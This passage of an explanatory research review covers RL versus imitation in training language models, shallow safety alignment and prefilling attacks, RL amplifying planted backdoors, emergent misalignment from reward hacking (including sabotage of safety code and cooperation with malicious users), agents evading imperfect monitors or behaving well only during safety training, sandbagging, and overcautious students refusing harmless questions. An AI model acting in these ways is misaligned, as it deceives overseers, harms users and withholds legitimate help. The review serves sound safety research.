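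The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, 5! × 7! is 604,800, which goes into 10! × 2! exactly 12 times. Here a + b exceeds n by 2. The question is how large this excess can be, and the proof shows that it can exceed any fixed multiple of log n for infinitely many n. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Set a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, so that the excess is k. The condition then says that the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m".
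2. By Kummer's theorem, a prime p divides "2m choose m" as many times as there are carries when adding m to itself in base p. For m = 5 and p = 2, the sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and "10 choose 5", which is 252, is divisible by 2 exactly twice.
3. A counting argument finds values of m that produce many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of one. The division in step 1 then works.

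The result was new, but the proof uses Kummer's theorem, which dates from the nineteenth century. Sothanaphan notes that the overall strategy is similar to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance.

Someone who thinks RL adds abilities can point out that nobody has shown a base model reaching such a proof by sampling. Even a model that knows each ingredient has to choose them in the right order from an enormous number of alternatives. If the base model's chance of doing so is one in a trillion, RL has made a practical difference.

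Someone who thinks RL only elicits abilities can reply that pre-training supplied the component skills, and that slightly raising the probability of each choice could be enough to combine them. The formal proof also came from a system that could check its work in Lean, so search contributed to the result.

The proof rules out the view that these systems can only repeat solutions from their training data, but it doesn't show which stage of training made the difference. The lack of such proofs from base models is also weak evidence for either side until someone uses a comparable amount of computation to look for them.

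### The missing comparison

Separating the causes would require a developer to save a large model at several stages and test every version on the same new problems:

| Version | What adding this stage would reveal |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained on text with no model-written reasoning | The starting point |
| The same model after further training on worked reasoning | The effect of reasoning data |
| The same model after RL | The effect of RL |
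| Each of the above, with many attempts and a checker | The effect of search at inference time |

The developer would have to give every version the same number of tokens per problem and check the reasoning as well as the answers. Running RL on both the first and second versions would show whether RL can replace the reasoning data or depends on it.

Published studies make parts of this comparison, but none appears to make all of it for a frontier model. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments control the whole training history, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters. DeepSeek tested a large model before and after RL with no SFT in between, but its main comparison uses a single attempt. Repeated-sampling studies cover many attempts, mostly with much smaller models. Laboratories rarely publish a frontier model's base-model results beside its final ones.

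Microsoft AI (2026) states that it used no model-written data in pre-training MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove such text from the material it collected. A mid-training stage then emphasized science, mathematics and programming to prepare the model for RL.

Even there, the later training stages are hard to separate. Microsoft ran RL both before and after the SFT that merged its specialist models, according to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter. DeepSeek likewise used R1-Zero to produce initial reasoning data for the full R1 model. In both cases, some of the reasoning data came from RL, so a fair comparison would have to trace the source of that data as well as the final model's training stages.

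## What error growth means for safety training by demonstration

Developers also use imitation to teach models good conduct. They collect example responses, such as a polite refusal to explain how to break into a house, and fine-tune the model to predict them. The examples cover situations their writers can imagine, but an agent 200 turns into a task may be in one that nobody imagined, partly because of its own earlier mistakes. Suppose it has deleted the wrong file and can either report this or hide it. If no example shows an agent admitting a mistake halfway through a task, the developer has little reason to expect this agent to report the deletion.

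### Safety training that fades after a few tokens

A version of this problem appears within single responses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pre-trained base models. On harmful answers, each chat model's predictions differed sharply from its base model's for the first few tokens and much less after that.

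Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its responses to a set of 330 harmful requests. These openings strongly affect the rest of the response. When Qi and colleagues made the pre-trained model, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time.

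Like the human player's laps in the kart experiment, safety demonstrations don't show how to recover from a mistake. People who write example refusals don't write responses that begin a bomb recipe and then stop partway. RL on the model's own responses doesn't fill this gap either. Once the model refuses from the first word, its samples contain no harmful openings, so the reward never affects how it continues after one.

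To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on recoveries. They took a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests, kept at most the first 100 tokens, and trained the model to refuse from there. Half the time they left out the harmful opening, and they mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behavior. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on the 330 requests.

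| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Supply the first 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Add an optimized string of text to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Try many sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

This follows DAgger's logic, since the model learns the right action in states that good demonstrations never reach. But in DAgger the learner reaches those states through its own actions. Here a jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote the bad openings, which makes the method closer to Pomerleau's synthetic images of a car near the edge of the road. It works for bad starts that the developer can anticipate. The 40-token test is well within the 100 tokens used in training, so it doesn't show what would happen hundreds of turns into an agent's run.

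Later work has extended safety training deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with training in stages, compared with 3.3 with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

A model that has begun a harmful response may already have much of the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a response, and examined the model's activations there. The further a harmful response had gone, the easier it was to distinguish from a harmless one using these activations. Activations at the ordinary tokens of the response gave a much weaker signal. Shallow safety training may therefore fail partly because the model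 does not act on this information.

### Correcting the model's own responses

In 2026 several groups applied on-policy distillation to safety. The teacher is often the same model as the student, but with extra instructions. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher receives a written safety policy that the student doesn't see.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pre-training data. They trained students of the same size in several ways, then fine-tuned each on grade-school mathematics, which often weakens safety training even though the data is harmless. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded.

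| Safety training | Before mathematics (%) | After mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT on safety and chat data | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| On-policy, teacher with standard safety training | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| On-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Before the mathematics training, the two methods with the safety-pretrained teacher looked equally good. Afterwards the off-policy student was three times as likely to comply as the on-policy student. Shang and colleagues attribute this to where the correction happens. On-policy training lowered the probability of harmful words at the points where the student would have written them, much more than off-policy training did. But the two methods also used KL divergence in opposite directions to measure the gap between student and teacher, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect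 of where the correction happens. It also tests whether safety survives more training, not whether it survives a long task.

On-policy training can only pass on what the teacher does well. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model written safety principles and used it as the teacher for a copy without them. The student became safer but much less helpful. On one benchmark, its answers won only 25% of helpfulness comparisons against the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and criticized them, while the student began by declining to help.

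The principles had made the teacher brief and overcautious, and the student copied this. GRPO, which also trains on the model's own outputs, kept helpfulness at 50.7% on the same benchmark with nearly the same gain in safety, so self-generated data wasn't the cause. On another benchmark, though, GRPO's score for complying with safe requests fell from 95 to 52. To fix the teacher, Wen and colleagues first trained it on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers.

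### Conduct over long runs

These experiments mostly score single responses. Li and colleagues' DAgger experiment used long agent runs, but measured how well the agents searched, edited and fixed code, not whether they behaved ethically.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how failures change as models reason and act for longer. They ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

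error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and it is high when a model consistently pursues the wrong goal. Variance is the scatter around that average, and it is high when a model does something different each time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

This share rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions for every frontier model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

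In one of their experiments, they used behavior cloning to train small transformers to copy the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let the models run on their own outputs. Incoherence rose as each run went on. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so larger models improved more at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

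Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets safer. If bias² falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and variance stays at 0.02, total error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper blurs this technical meaning with the ordinary one. Another LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that the pattern in the comparison within questions may come from the questions and not the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can.

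The second objection is a good one, so the cause of the pattern is still uncertain. The results also don't show that agents do more harm later in a run. A direct test would put an agent in the same ethically difficult situation at turn 5 and turn 200, with and without earlier misconduct in its history. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test on arithmetic and found that earlier errors caused new ones. Earlier misconduct could plausibly cause more misconduct in the same way.

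Averaging several attempts reduces variance. With o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email.

### When nobody can undo the act

If cost measures harm, with at most one unit per step, then u in DAgger's uTε bound is the most harm that one wrong action can add to the total when the expert takes over afterwards.

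Suppose an agent chooses wrongly at one step in 10,000, measured in the states it reaches itself. If its worst mistake is to misfile a document, and this adds two units of harm in total when the expert takes over and fixes it, then u = 2. Over 1,000 steps the expected extra harm is at most 2 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2 units. Over 2,000 steps it is at most 0.4 units, so harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

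Now suppose the agent can delete the only copy of a database that every later step needs. The expert can't restore it, so one mistake at the start adds a unit to the total at every step, and u = T. The bound is then T²ε, which is 100 units for 1,000 steps and 400 for 2,000. As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, training on the learner's own states has no better guarantee than plain copying in this case.

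The size of u depends on how much harm remains after the best possible response, so u can still be small when an act is irreversible. Nobody can unsend a rude email, but if it does one unit of harm and changes nothing later, u is 1.

The bound also treats every mistake as the worst one. The same proof allows a finer count that separates reversible mistakes (r) from irreversible ones (i):

extra harm ≤ T × (u_r ε_r + u_i ε_i)

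Suppose a task has T = 1,000 steps. Reversible mistakes happen at one step in 1,000 and do 2 units of harm each, while irreversible ones happen at one step in 100,000 and do 1,000 units each. Over the whole task, the reversible mistakes add at most 2 units of harm on average, and the irreversible ones, though a hundred times rarer, add at most 10.

Recovery examples help with the first kind of mistake, because a model that stops halfway through a harmful answer still withholds the rest. The second kind can't be undone, so the model has to learn to stop before it acts. Expert labels on states the model itself reaches can help here too. In the kart experiment, DAgger's learner learned to steer away from the edge because the expert labeled states near the edge. Letting a half-trained agent find such states is only acceptable in a simulation or a sandbox, where its mistakes do no real damage.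 A developer can also reduce u by keeping backups or requiring a person's approval before a deletion.

### The missing expert

DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in every state the learner reaches. Its performance bound, J(π*) + uTε, is relative to that expert, so if the expert's conduct, J(π*), is poor, the conduct of a student who imitates the expert perfectly will be too. An expert who doesn't know how to repair a mistake also makes u larger.

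In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an untrained student model begin answering harmful requests and a teacher finish the responses. The teacher was the same model with instructions to refuse such requests. The rescue rate, which is the share of complete responses that were safe, dropped steeply as the student's part got longer. The teacher's corrections were therefore least reliable late in the response, where plain demonstrations also give the least guidance.

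The method caps the student's responses at one of three lengths, choosing the longest at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of them. Training began at 128 tokens, and after 50 steps the student's openings had improved enough to allow 1,024. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave safe responses 86.1% of the time, compared with 82.8% when training used 1,024 tokens throughout. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that bad labels can cancel out the benefit of training on the right states.

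A weaker supervisor is sometimes good enough. Shang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter teacher also improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After the mathematics fine-tuning, 11.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 16.7% for standard safety training. A teacher can refuse a request for a weapon without knowing how to build one, because it only has to recognize the request.

Other judgments require as much skill as the work itself. If a model writes 10,000 lines of code that its reviewers can't follow, they can't tell which lines should be different or whether the code hides a security flaw. They may prefer code that looks safer. DAgger would then train the model to produce what looks safe to its reviewers, and more labels would only make it better at this. Using a copy of the model as the teacher avoids the gap in skill, but the copy will miss any harm the model can't recognize.

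### Could plain demonstrations be enough?

Foster and colleagues' log-loss theorem is a reason for optimism because it implies that a developer could train a model on enough complete runs of an agent behaving well, without ever needing labels on the model's mistakes. This requires the theorem's conditions to hold for good conduct: a capped total cost, shared parameters, and a deterministic expert that the model can represent.

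Qi and colleagues' results don't contradict the theorem, which covers only runs in which the model writes every token itself, starting from the same kinds of task as the demonstrations. A model that almost never begins a harmful answer can satisfy the theorem and still fail when an attacker writes the opening of its answer.

But the guarantee is weak where a single failure would be a disaster. In the earlier example, with a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the model could still depart from the expert in up to 1.8% of runs. Guaranteeing fewer than one departure in a million runs would take about 18 million demonstrations, no matter how short the runs were.

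The assumption of a deterministic expert is doubtful for human values, because people disagree. Suppose 5% of the people who write demonstrations would hide an embarrassing mistake. A perfect clone of the group would hide 5% of its embarrassing mistakes. If it makes 50 of them and decides independently whether to hide each one, there is a 92% chance that it hides at least one. Under the theorem, this is still a success, because the model matches its expert.

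The most doubtful assumption is that the model can represent the expert. People's moral judgments draw on things that never appear in the text, such as what they know about the person asking, or a consequence they noticed but didn't mention. The model is trained only on the response and has to approximate the rest. With this kind of mismatch, the error growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found can return, and having the expert label the states the model reaches wouldn't necessarily remove it.

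## Whether RL creates or selects a model's traits

The dispute about ability has a counterpart for conduct. A trait is a tendency that shows up in a model's outputs, such as admitting uncertainty, flattering users or cheating on tasks. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, perhaps it also only makes existing traits more or less common. That would support a reassuring argument:

1. RL mostly selects among behaviors that the model already shows.
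2. Earlier training therefore decides which traits can emerge.
3. Inspecting a model before RL therefore reveals much about how it will behave afterwards.

The claim that RL selects traits a model already has is almost always true if taken literally, because a language model gives every possible output a probability above zero. But an inspector can't find a behavior that occurs once in a billion outputs. Inspecting a model before RL works only if the traits that RL will bring out are already common enough to notice.

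### Traits that spread without earning reward

RL can make a trait more common even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for this. Let s be 1 if an output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the trait's share = average of (ω × s) − average of s = Cov(ω, s)

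Both averages are over outputs from the model before the update. The average of ω × s is the trait's new share, and the average of s is its old share. Since ω averages to 1, the difference between them is the covariance of ω and s. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. If an update makes those answers 1.3 times as likely on average and the others 0.925 times as likely, the share of flattering answers rises to 26%. This can happen even if the reward depends only on correctness, because the flattering answers happened to be correct more often.

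Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and earned reward only for correct answers. The hints were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The trait was a tendency to follow wrong hints, measured on 512 other questions. Over 100 updates, the sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change in this tendency.

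The match shows that researchers can estimate the covariance well from samples, but not that they can predict which traits RL will favor, because computing ω requires the model from after the update. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a trait is, and tests it on several RL pipelines. The aim is to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove those pressures.

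If no answer ever shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. But weak selection can turn a very rare trait into a common one. Suppose a trait appears in one answer in 10,000, and each update multiplies its odds by 1.02. After 250 updates it appears in 1.4% of answers, and after 500 it appears in 67%.

### From 0.2% to 98%

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found growth on this scale in real models. They used SFT to plant an unwanted behavior in two agents, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. After SFT, the behavior appeared in at most 0.2% of runs. They then ran RL without altering its data, reward or algorithm. The behavior helped the agents get correct answers, so RL reinforced it. Its rate rose to 40–98% on prompts like those in training and 13–30% on held-out prompts.

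This supports the claims about selection and earlier training, since RL amplified a behavior that SFT had introduced. It also counts heavily against relying on inspection. An inspector who draws 500 samples has a 63% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs 0.2% of the time, and a 5% chance if it occurs 0.01% of the time. Even seeing the behavior wouldn't show how RL would change it, because that depends on how much reward the behavior earns.

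Automated auditing didn't solve the problem either. When Lai and colleagues had language models look for the planted pattern, only 4.5% of the alarms were correct.

### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

The behavior that spread in Lai and colleagues' experiment earned reward, but training can also spread misconduct that earns none. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to reward hack, which means to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task. They then ran RL on real coding tasks that they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own training.

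The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing those tasks, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

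As one remedy, the researchers kept the reward the same but told the model in the RL prompt that exploiting the checker was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that pre-training text links forbidden cheating, but not permitted cheating, with other bad conduct, so reinforcing forbidden cheating also strengthens the other misconduct.

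Earlier training therefore mattered a great deal, because it seems to have supplied the link. But it didn't determine the result. Two runs from similar starting points ended with very different behavior after a one-line change to the prompt, and inspecting only the starting model would not have revealed that difference.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a reason to expect rule-breaking even when developers punish it. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent completes the mission 40% of the time when it follows the rule and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Completing the mission earns 1, the monitor catches 10% of violations, and each caught violation loses 3. Breaking the rule then earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on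 average, compared with 0.4 for following it.

If the monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rule earns only 0.3, so the agent no longer gains by breaking it. But the agent can also raise its reward by learning to avoid the monitor, so more training can make it less safe. Baum adds that an agent able to recognize safety training can learn to follow the rules only during that training, which resembles the gap between behavior in chats and in agent tasks in Anthropic's experiment.

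### Rewarding good conduct

If bad conduct can spread beyond the tasks that RL trains, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. For example, a model might have to admit uncertainty about a scientific result instead of overstating it. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary RL and compared the resulting model with a baseline trained from the same starting point with equal RL computation.

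The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of conduct, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. The evaluations overlap in what they measure, so the 44 improvements aren't independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health when the trait data covered only health conversations, and it still improved on health when the data left out health and science.

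The gains also survived some attempts to undo them. Prompts telling the models to adopt a harmful persona did less damage to the trained model than to the baseline, while prompts asking for helpful health answers worked equally well on both. Training on bad medical advice damaged the trained model's behavior on topics other than health much less than it damaged a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no RL, so the protection could have come from RL in general.

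OpenAI did not release its data or training environments. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate its work with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved on the trained traits in new subjects and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it resisted harmful personas better. The effects were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small.

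Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough for the newer models, and that those models had less room to improve. The covariance formula makes the second explanation plausible. RL can select between answers only if they differ, and the variance of a trait that appears in a share x of answers is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 when half the answers are honest and about 0.02 when 98% are. The weaker results could also mean that good conduct spreads less readily than OpenAI's study suggests, and two extra models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

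### How much the starting model decides

Some traits come from training before RL. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced several of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to SFT on another model's outputs. These included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one highly contrived scenario. Removing the examples that showed a trait often failed to remove the trait. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher model removed both date confusion and blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not.

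Something in the teacher's other answers therefore carried the traits, and the researchers still don't know what. So earlier training can determine a model's traits without leaving signs that someone inspecting the data would recognize. The teacher may also have acquired a trait through its own RL, in which case SFT passes the result of that RL on to a new model.

Training the same starting model can also produce very different results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times on Qwen3.5-2B, using the model's own ratings of its answers as rewards. The model rated each answer from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Half the runs used one wording of the rating request and half used another, and all 60 used the same prompts in the same order. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. After 600 steps, some versions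 claimed to be conscious, one style of answer expressed party loyalty, and another consisted of hyphenated nonsense.

This is a toy study of a small model with an unusually loose reward. With a checker that accepts only correct programs, the outcome would depend less on chance. But even a strict checker doesn't test most aspects of a model's behavior, and small early differences in these could grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. A behavior that is slightly more common early in training appears in more samples, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes even more common.

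A model's traits after RL may depend on the range of training tasks as well as on the starting model. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, finds that reward-seeking (reasoning about what will earn reward instead of about the task itself) can dominate even from a lower starting probability if the training tasks are diverse enough. One likely reason is that reasoning about reward is useful in every task, while RL reinforces a task-specific habit only in that task.

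Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for reward-seeking. Researchers fine-tune a model on invented documents that describe what its grader likes and what some other authority, such as the user, likes, then check whom the model tries to please. Repeating the test on checkpoints from different stages of RL shows whether reward-seeking grows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not reproduce a reported increase. So RLVR doesn't always produce this trait, though one open model is weak evidence about much longer RL runs.

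Inspecting a model before RL is least informative when RL teaches it something new. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied how models' written reasoning sometimes drifts into strange, seemingly meaningless language. Koller proves that SFT limits this drift, while RLVR does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when the model had to learn reasoning that could not be elicited from the base model. If this holds for large models, their reasoning becomes harder to read in the same cases where RL adds ability.

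RL can only reward or penalize what the model tries, so developers can influence its results without changing the reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that they should therefore also shape which motivations the model explores. Anthropic's one-line prompt change illustrates how much the context of exploration can matter.

### Whether RL changes a model less than SFT

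A weaker version of the argument for inspection is that RL stays close to its starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found some support for this in *RL's Razor*. When they trained models on a new task with RL and with SFT until both performed equally well, the RL models retained more of their earlier abilities. Across methods, forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

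The proposed explanation for why RL causes less forgetting than SFT is that a task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training reinforces those the model already tends to produce. SFT pulls the model towards whichever solution the examples contain. In a small test, SFT on examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than RL. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training moved the model, and RL moved it less than ordinary SFT did.

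The closest policy that always solves a problem can still be far from the base model. If the base model solves the problem with probability p, this policy keeps only the correct answers and divides their probabilities by p. Its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/p), which is 0.69 if the base model succeeds half the time and 13.8 if it succeeds once in a million attempts.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because average measures of change can easily miss a rare behavior that matters a great deal. Suppose RL raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a hundred and keeps the relative probabilities of all other actions the same. The KL divergence is about 0.08, much less than for learning the problem that the model already solved half the time.

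### Imitation as a safety property

An older idea in AI safety is that imitating people limits danger, because if people would almost never take a disastrous action, an accurate imitator would almost never take it either. A system that instead searches for the highest-scoring action might choose one that no person would consider.

Taylor (2016) gave this idea an exact form in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as an imitation of people, and ranks the actions by score. It then samples from the top share q of that distribution. With q = 0.01, it behaves like someone who draws 100 human-like actions and picks one of the best. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any measure of harm that is never negative,

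expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the imitator

If the imitator takes a disastrous action once in 10 million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100,000. The method's main attraction is that the developer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous.

But the same limit applies to success. If people succeed at a task once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows harm to become a million times more likely. The bound also weakens over long tasks if the system quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

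RL with a KL penalty has a similar limit. In the formula for its best policy, the probability of a rewarded answer grows by a factor of

e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β))

which is close to 1/p when the penalty is weak. RL that makes a model reliable at a task it used to solve with probability p is therefore about as permissive as a quantilizer with q = p. On a task the base model solves half the time, harmful behavior can at most roughly double. On one it almost never solves, imitation of people gives little protection.

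Suppose the base model solves a task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and fools the checker once in 10,000. At β = 0.1, the best policy does each about 41% of the time. Cheating was very rare before RL and became common, even though the formula only reweights what the base model already did. Real training can also do worse than the formula, as when RL strengthened wrong moves in the chess models.

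So a model that began as an imitator doesn't automatically keep the safety of imitation after RL. How much it keeps depends on how strongly RL selects and on whether the reward separates good conduct from bad. The argument also assumes that the model starts as a good imitation, and shallow safety training doesn't ensure this.

### What a capability test can rule out

Before deciding how to release a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

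Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied the second possibility in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. It could also restore other abilities, including some locked with different passwords. When the researchers could only score answers and had no demonstrations, RL often worked too, but less reliably, because it needs some successes to reinforce.

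A test that uses only prompts can therefore greatly understate what a model could do after a little training. According to the formula for the best policy, training with β = 0.1 can raise a success rate from 0.1% to 96%. A tester who makes ten attempts before training has only a 1% chance of seeing a success.

Fine-tuning during a test creates a different problem, since it might teach an ability instead of revealing one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full scores, but it sometimes raised ordinary models' scores too, so the second team couldn't tell from an increase alone which models had been underperforming on purpose. Whether the training taught or revealed an ability often matters less for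 judging risk, because if one demonstration is enough to produce a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model can get it.

If long RL training adds ability, a low score before RL does not set an upper limit on what the final model can do. Brief fine-tuning on a long task might achieve little, but RL on the task's separate steps could make the whole task feasible later.

| Model and test | What a low score leaves open |
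|---|---|
| Before RL, prompts only | Hidden abilities, and any that RL adds |
| Before RL, with brief fine-tuning | Abilities that need longer RL |
| After RL, prompts only | Abilities that a user could bring out by fine-tuning |
| After RL, with fine-tuning | Abilities that need more training or better tools than the testers used |

Like a claim about pass@k, a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability means little unless it states how many attempts the testers made, how much they trained the model, and with what data. For a model whose weights are public, the testers' effort would need to match what a capable attacker could do. For a model still in RL, the developer would need to repeat the test as training continues, because a trait or ability can stay rare for hundreds of updates and then quickly become common.
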